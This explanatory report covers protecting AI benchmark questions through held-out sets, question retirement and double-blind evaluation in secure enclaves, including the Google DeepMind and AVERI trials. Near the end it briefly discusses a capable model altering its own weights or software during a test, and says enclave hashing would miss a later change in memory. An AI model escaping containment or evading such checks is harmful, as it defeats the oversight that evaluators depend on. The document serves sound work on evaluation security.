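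A final set used once removes the gain from both selection and tuning, and the owner doesn't need to know how many versions a developer tried. The main drawback is lower precision. If an owner with 240 tasks keeps half for the final score, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 4.6 points for a model that solves half the tasks. The owner also has to avoid using the set again, since a second use gives developers a score to work from.

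A final set is harder to keep hidden when the model is commercial, because even a single use exposes the questions to the developer. The owner would need a new final set for each important release, or would again have to trust the developer to honor zero data retention.

**Retiring questions** is the only one of these measures that addresses both kinds of leak. Having copies of old questions, or having tuned a model to scores on them, helps a developer much less on a new set. Retirement also lets the owner publish the old questions so outsiders can check them for errors. It has the same drawbacks as any refreshed benchmark.

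The ARC Prize Foundation retires its benchmarks gradually. It has announced that 2026 will be ARC-AGI-2's last year in an official Kaggle competition, but it still tests new commercial models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The semi-private tasks for ARC-AGI-1 date from 2024, so AI companies' servers have been receiving them for about two years. Scores on these tasks therefore depend more on companies having deleted the tasks than scores on ARC-AGI-3 do, because its hidden games have been in use only since March 2026.

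## Testing in which neither side sees the other's secrets

An evaluator with hidden questions can test a commercial model by sending them to the developer's servers and relying on zero data retention. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights (its parameters) to run on the evaluator's own machines, but developers almost never agree to this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

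A developer needs to protect its model's weights because it can't recall a stolen copy. An evaluator can replace leaked questions, but scores may mislead people until it discovers the leak, and questions about bioweapons or hacking can be dangerous in themselves. Because outside testing is mostly voluntary, a method that protected only the questions would attract few developers.

In a double-blind evaluation, the owners of the model and the test questions put both inside a sealed part of a computer, where neither owner can read what the other has put in.

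### What a secure enclave guarantees

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. People who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust can use one for protection. Without it, the company could read their data, or run a different program from the one they sent and return false results.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates showing which public keys belong to its chips. An outsider can therefore tell a genuine chip from a program imitating one.

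The chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A cloud engineer who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

To show which software it has loaded, the chip signs a report containing hashes of that software. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, hashes the next layer before starting it. A common way to combine the hashes is

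Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Lᵢ))

where Lᵢ is layer i of the software, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two values end to end, and Mᵢ is the running fingerprint. A change to any layer alters every later fingerprint, so the last one covers the whole stack.

Engineers call this procedure remote attestation. Before sending any data, a user checks the chip's signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If the software's source code is public and every build produces an identical file, the user can calculate the expected hashes independently. The user also supplies a random number for the enclave to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

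Attestation proves that the approved software is running, but not that the software is safe. A program that copied every question to the developer would pass the check if both sides had approved it. Somebody therefore has to read the code, and the enclave's operating system must not have features, such as remote login, that would let an administrator change the program later.

### How two parties share one enclave

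A double-blind evaluation has to protect two users of the same enclave from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and each send in a balance. The enclave would output who is richer, delete the balances and shut down.

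Testing an AI model is harder because the code can be secret too. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, may contain trade secrets, and so may the evaluator's grading code. Each side wants to inspect the other's code without showing its own.

The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list can include adding two arrays of numbers, because that sends nothing over the network, but not opening an internet connection. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list. The evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read, knowing that the code has no direct way to send the questions out.

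PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the process:

1. One side rents the enclave. This lets it switch the enclave off, but gives it no other privilege.
2. Both sides request the attestation report and check it.
3. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can supply a fake version of its model or test for the other to work with.
4. Each side uploads its code and secret material through an encrypted connection. The enclave creates the keys for this when it starts and puts the public one in its signed report, so the sender knows that only that enclave can decrypt the material.
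5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should receive them.

The results need as much care as the code because only they are supposed to leave the test environment, and an evaluator's program could hide pieces of the model in them. A model with 20 billion parameters at two bytes each has 40 gigabytes of weights, while a thousand 500-word answers take up about three megabytes. Smuggling out the whole model in files of that size would take more than 13,000 runs.

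The questions are much easier to steal because a thousand of them, at 50 words each, take up only about 300 kilobytes. Hidden code that can't use the network might still signal to the machine's operator by varying how hard the processor works. At ten bits per second, copying all the questions this way would take nearly three days, so a short run would leak only some of them.

### The trials in 2024 and 2026

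In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tried an early version of this kind of testing with public material, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The test ran in a secure enclave that combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

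Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the evaluation code both sides had approved. But the trial did not hide the model's architecture, which a developer would want to keep secret in a real test.

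Google DeepMind announced the first tests with real secrets on both sides on August 27, 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. No model had ever processed these prompts, which came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives hazardous answers. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

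The AVERI test used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100. Google sent the weights into the enclave, and AVERI encrypted the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

The participants published the method but no safety score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses money from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. The trials show that two organisations can complete such a test, but not whether scores change when the developer cannot see the prompts.

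Trask and colleagues estimate that running the model in an enclave would add less than 5% to computing time, based on Nvidia's figure for the H100, so a ten-hour test would take at most half an hour longer. They found that the main burden was negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. Standard contracts and software could reduce that work, but each developer's inference code will still need its own review.

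### What the evaluator still has to trust

Even in the ideal design, both sides have to trust the chip maker. It vouches for the keys, and its lowest-level software is closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the enclave, which is unlikely if they are separate businesses with reputations to protect.

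In the Gemini tests, however, Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model being tested. It also had other roles that it would not have in the ideal design.

| | Ideal design | Gemini test with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machines | A cloud company with no stake in the result | Google |
| Attestation report | The chip maker's certificates back it, and each side checks it | Google's services sign and verify it |
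| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it and get identical hashes | The source is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds |
| Inference code | Open, or limited to agreed functions | Includes proprietary code that AVERI could not fully inspect |

Google's engineers judged that it would take too much work to rebuild Flash-Lite using only open-source components, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing this. A determined group inside Google could have tried to falsify the attestation or hide a leak in the code that AVERI could not read, though there is no evidence that anyone did. The statement in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong.

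The arrangement still protected the prompts better than a promise to delete them would have. Many leaks would be accidents, such as a forgotten log or backup, but an ordinary log outside the enclave could not have captured the unencrypted prompts. Google's model server also exchanged data with the other software through a channel that exists only within a single machine. A leak would probably have required deliberate effort, and the people involved would have risked being caught.

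Using another company's cloud would remove much of Google's control. The 2024 trial relied on attestation services from Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which was a party to the test. But Google would have to put its weights in a competitor's data centre and rely on the same enclave technology to keep them secret. If a developer were willing to do that, it would be a good sign that it trusts enclaves.

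Enclaves have had security flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing, as well as active attacks and memory aliasing, which makes two addresses refer to the same physical memory. A cloud operator is well placed to try such attacks because it has physical access to the machines. Attestation lets a user reject a chip or software version with a known flaw, but it can't reveal flaws that nobody has reported.

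### Whether customers use the same model

An evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the developer sells. *Double Blind Evals* describes no check of this for Gemini. A developer could supply a more cautious version for a safety test, or a more capable one for a mathematics test, and the enclave would run whichever model it was given. Even an honest developer could create a mismatch by updating its public model after the test. The two versions of OpenAI's o3 show how much a model can change between testing and release.

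The enclave could hash the weights and include the hash in its signed report. If the developer later gave an auditor the weights of its public model, the auditor could check whether their hash matched. But outsiders would still have to trust that the public service was using those weights, unless the service also ran in enclaves and produced attestation reports.

An easier check is to put the same public questions to the model in the enclave and the model customers use. Comparing total scores would catch only large differences. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of three points could easily be due to chance. Comparing individual answers would be more sensitive, though small differences in hardware and software can make the same model answer differently.

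Besides the model's weights, a commercial chatbot may include instructions that the developer adds to every conversation and filters that block dangerous requests. A model tested without them could look less safe than the product, so the evaluator has to decide whether to put the complete product in the enclave, which would mean more code to review.

### Grading answers the developer can't see

The evaluator can still read the answers when they are sealed from the developer. In the test with AVERI, the evaluator's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Trask and colleagues' general design is stricter because only aggregate scores leave the enclave, but it requires the grading to happen inside.

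Grading inside the enclave is simple for tests like ARC-AGI or FrontierMath, where a short program compares each answer with the official one. Open-ended answers take more work. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, AILuminate normally uses a set of AI models to decide which responses break its guidelines. These models could run in the enclave beside the tested model if there were enough memory. A grading model available only through another company's servers would not work, because the answers would have to leave the enclave, and they often reveal the question.

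Secret grading makes it hard for the developer to challenge mistakes. If AVERI wrongly classed a safe response as dangerous, Google could not read the response and object. An independent expert could review a random sample of the grades under a confidentiality agreement. Detailed feedback would help the developer more in fixing the model, but it would also reveal more about the prompts.

### Larger models and agents

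Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a poor stand-in for the leading models of 2026. Kilpatrick and Gleicher (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available*, introduced it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and it was about a year old at the time of the tests. It fitted on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, and fewer once the model's working memory is included.

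A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 such processors just to hold its weights. The processors would have to exchange data constantly over encrypted connections, and every machine would need attestation. The 2024 trial's organisers warned that the timing of communication between processors could reveal proprietary details of a model. Trask and colleagues name large clusters as their next goal, so no one has yet demonstrated a double-blind test of a leading model.

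Agents raise a different difficulty because many need tools. A tool that works offline can go into the enclave with the model. ARC-AGI-3's games or a software project with its automated tests could run there. FrontierMath Erdős already gives models an offline collection of mathematics papers instead of the web. But each tool adds software that both sides must review.

Web access would defeat the purpose of double-blind testing because the model's queries could reveal the questions to its developer, for example if Google's model used Google Search. An evaluator could supply a stored copy of part of the web instead, but that would not test how well an agent handles live websites. Double-blind testing therefore suits mathematics, coding and puzzles better than tasks such as booking travel or researching current news.

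Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could also help contain a very capable model during a cybersecurity test. They write that if the model altered its own weights or the surrounding software, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the attestation they describe hashes software as it loads, so a later change in memory would go unnoticed unless another program kept checking.

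### What sealed questions leave unsolved

An enclave keeps questions out of training data, but a developer that learns its scores can still test many versions and publish the luckiest score. Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, according to MINT Research. The evaluator can limit how many runs it approves, but it doesn't need an enclave to do that.

Developers can also still train on similar material. MLCommons publishes the categories of hazardous prompt that AILuminate covers, the kinds of user who might write them, and the guidelines for judging responses, so a developer can write thousands of matching prompts. This is partly desirable for a safety test, since a model that learns to refuse such requests is safer, but the model may learn to refuse only those that resemble the published categories.

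### Adoption

Google is the only developer known to have put its own secret model through a double-blind test. Anthropic's 2024 trial used GPT-2, and no other company appears to have followed Google since August.

The method could have helped in ARC Prize's dispute with Anthropic over Claude Fable 5. The foundation could have tested the model in an enclave without leaving its puzzles on Anthropic's servers for 30 days. Anthropic could not have monitored the prompts for misuse, but it would have known who was running the test and approved the code beforehand, so the risk would have been smaller than exempting a customer's whole account. If the US standards agency NIST wants to test closed models on datasets that developers never see, it will likewise need either the weights or something like an enclave.

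Regulation may give developers a stronger reason to adopt the method. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. MINT Research reports that Carly Tryens of AVERI argues such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. But the Illinois audits concern compliance with the law, so a company could satisfy them without running a benchmark in an enclave.
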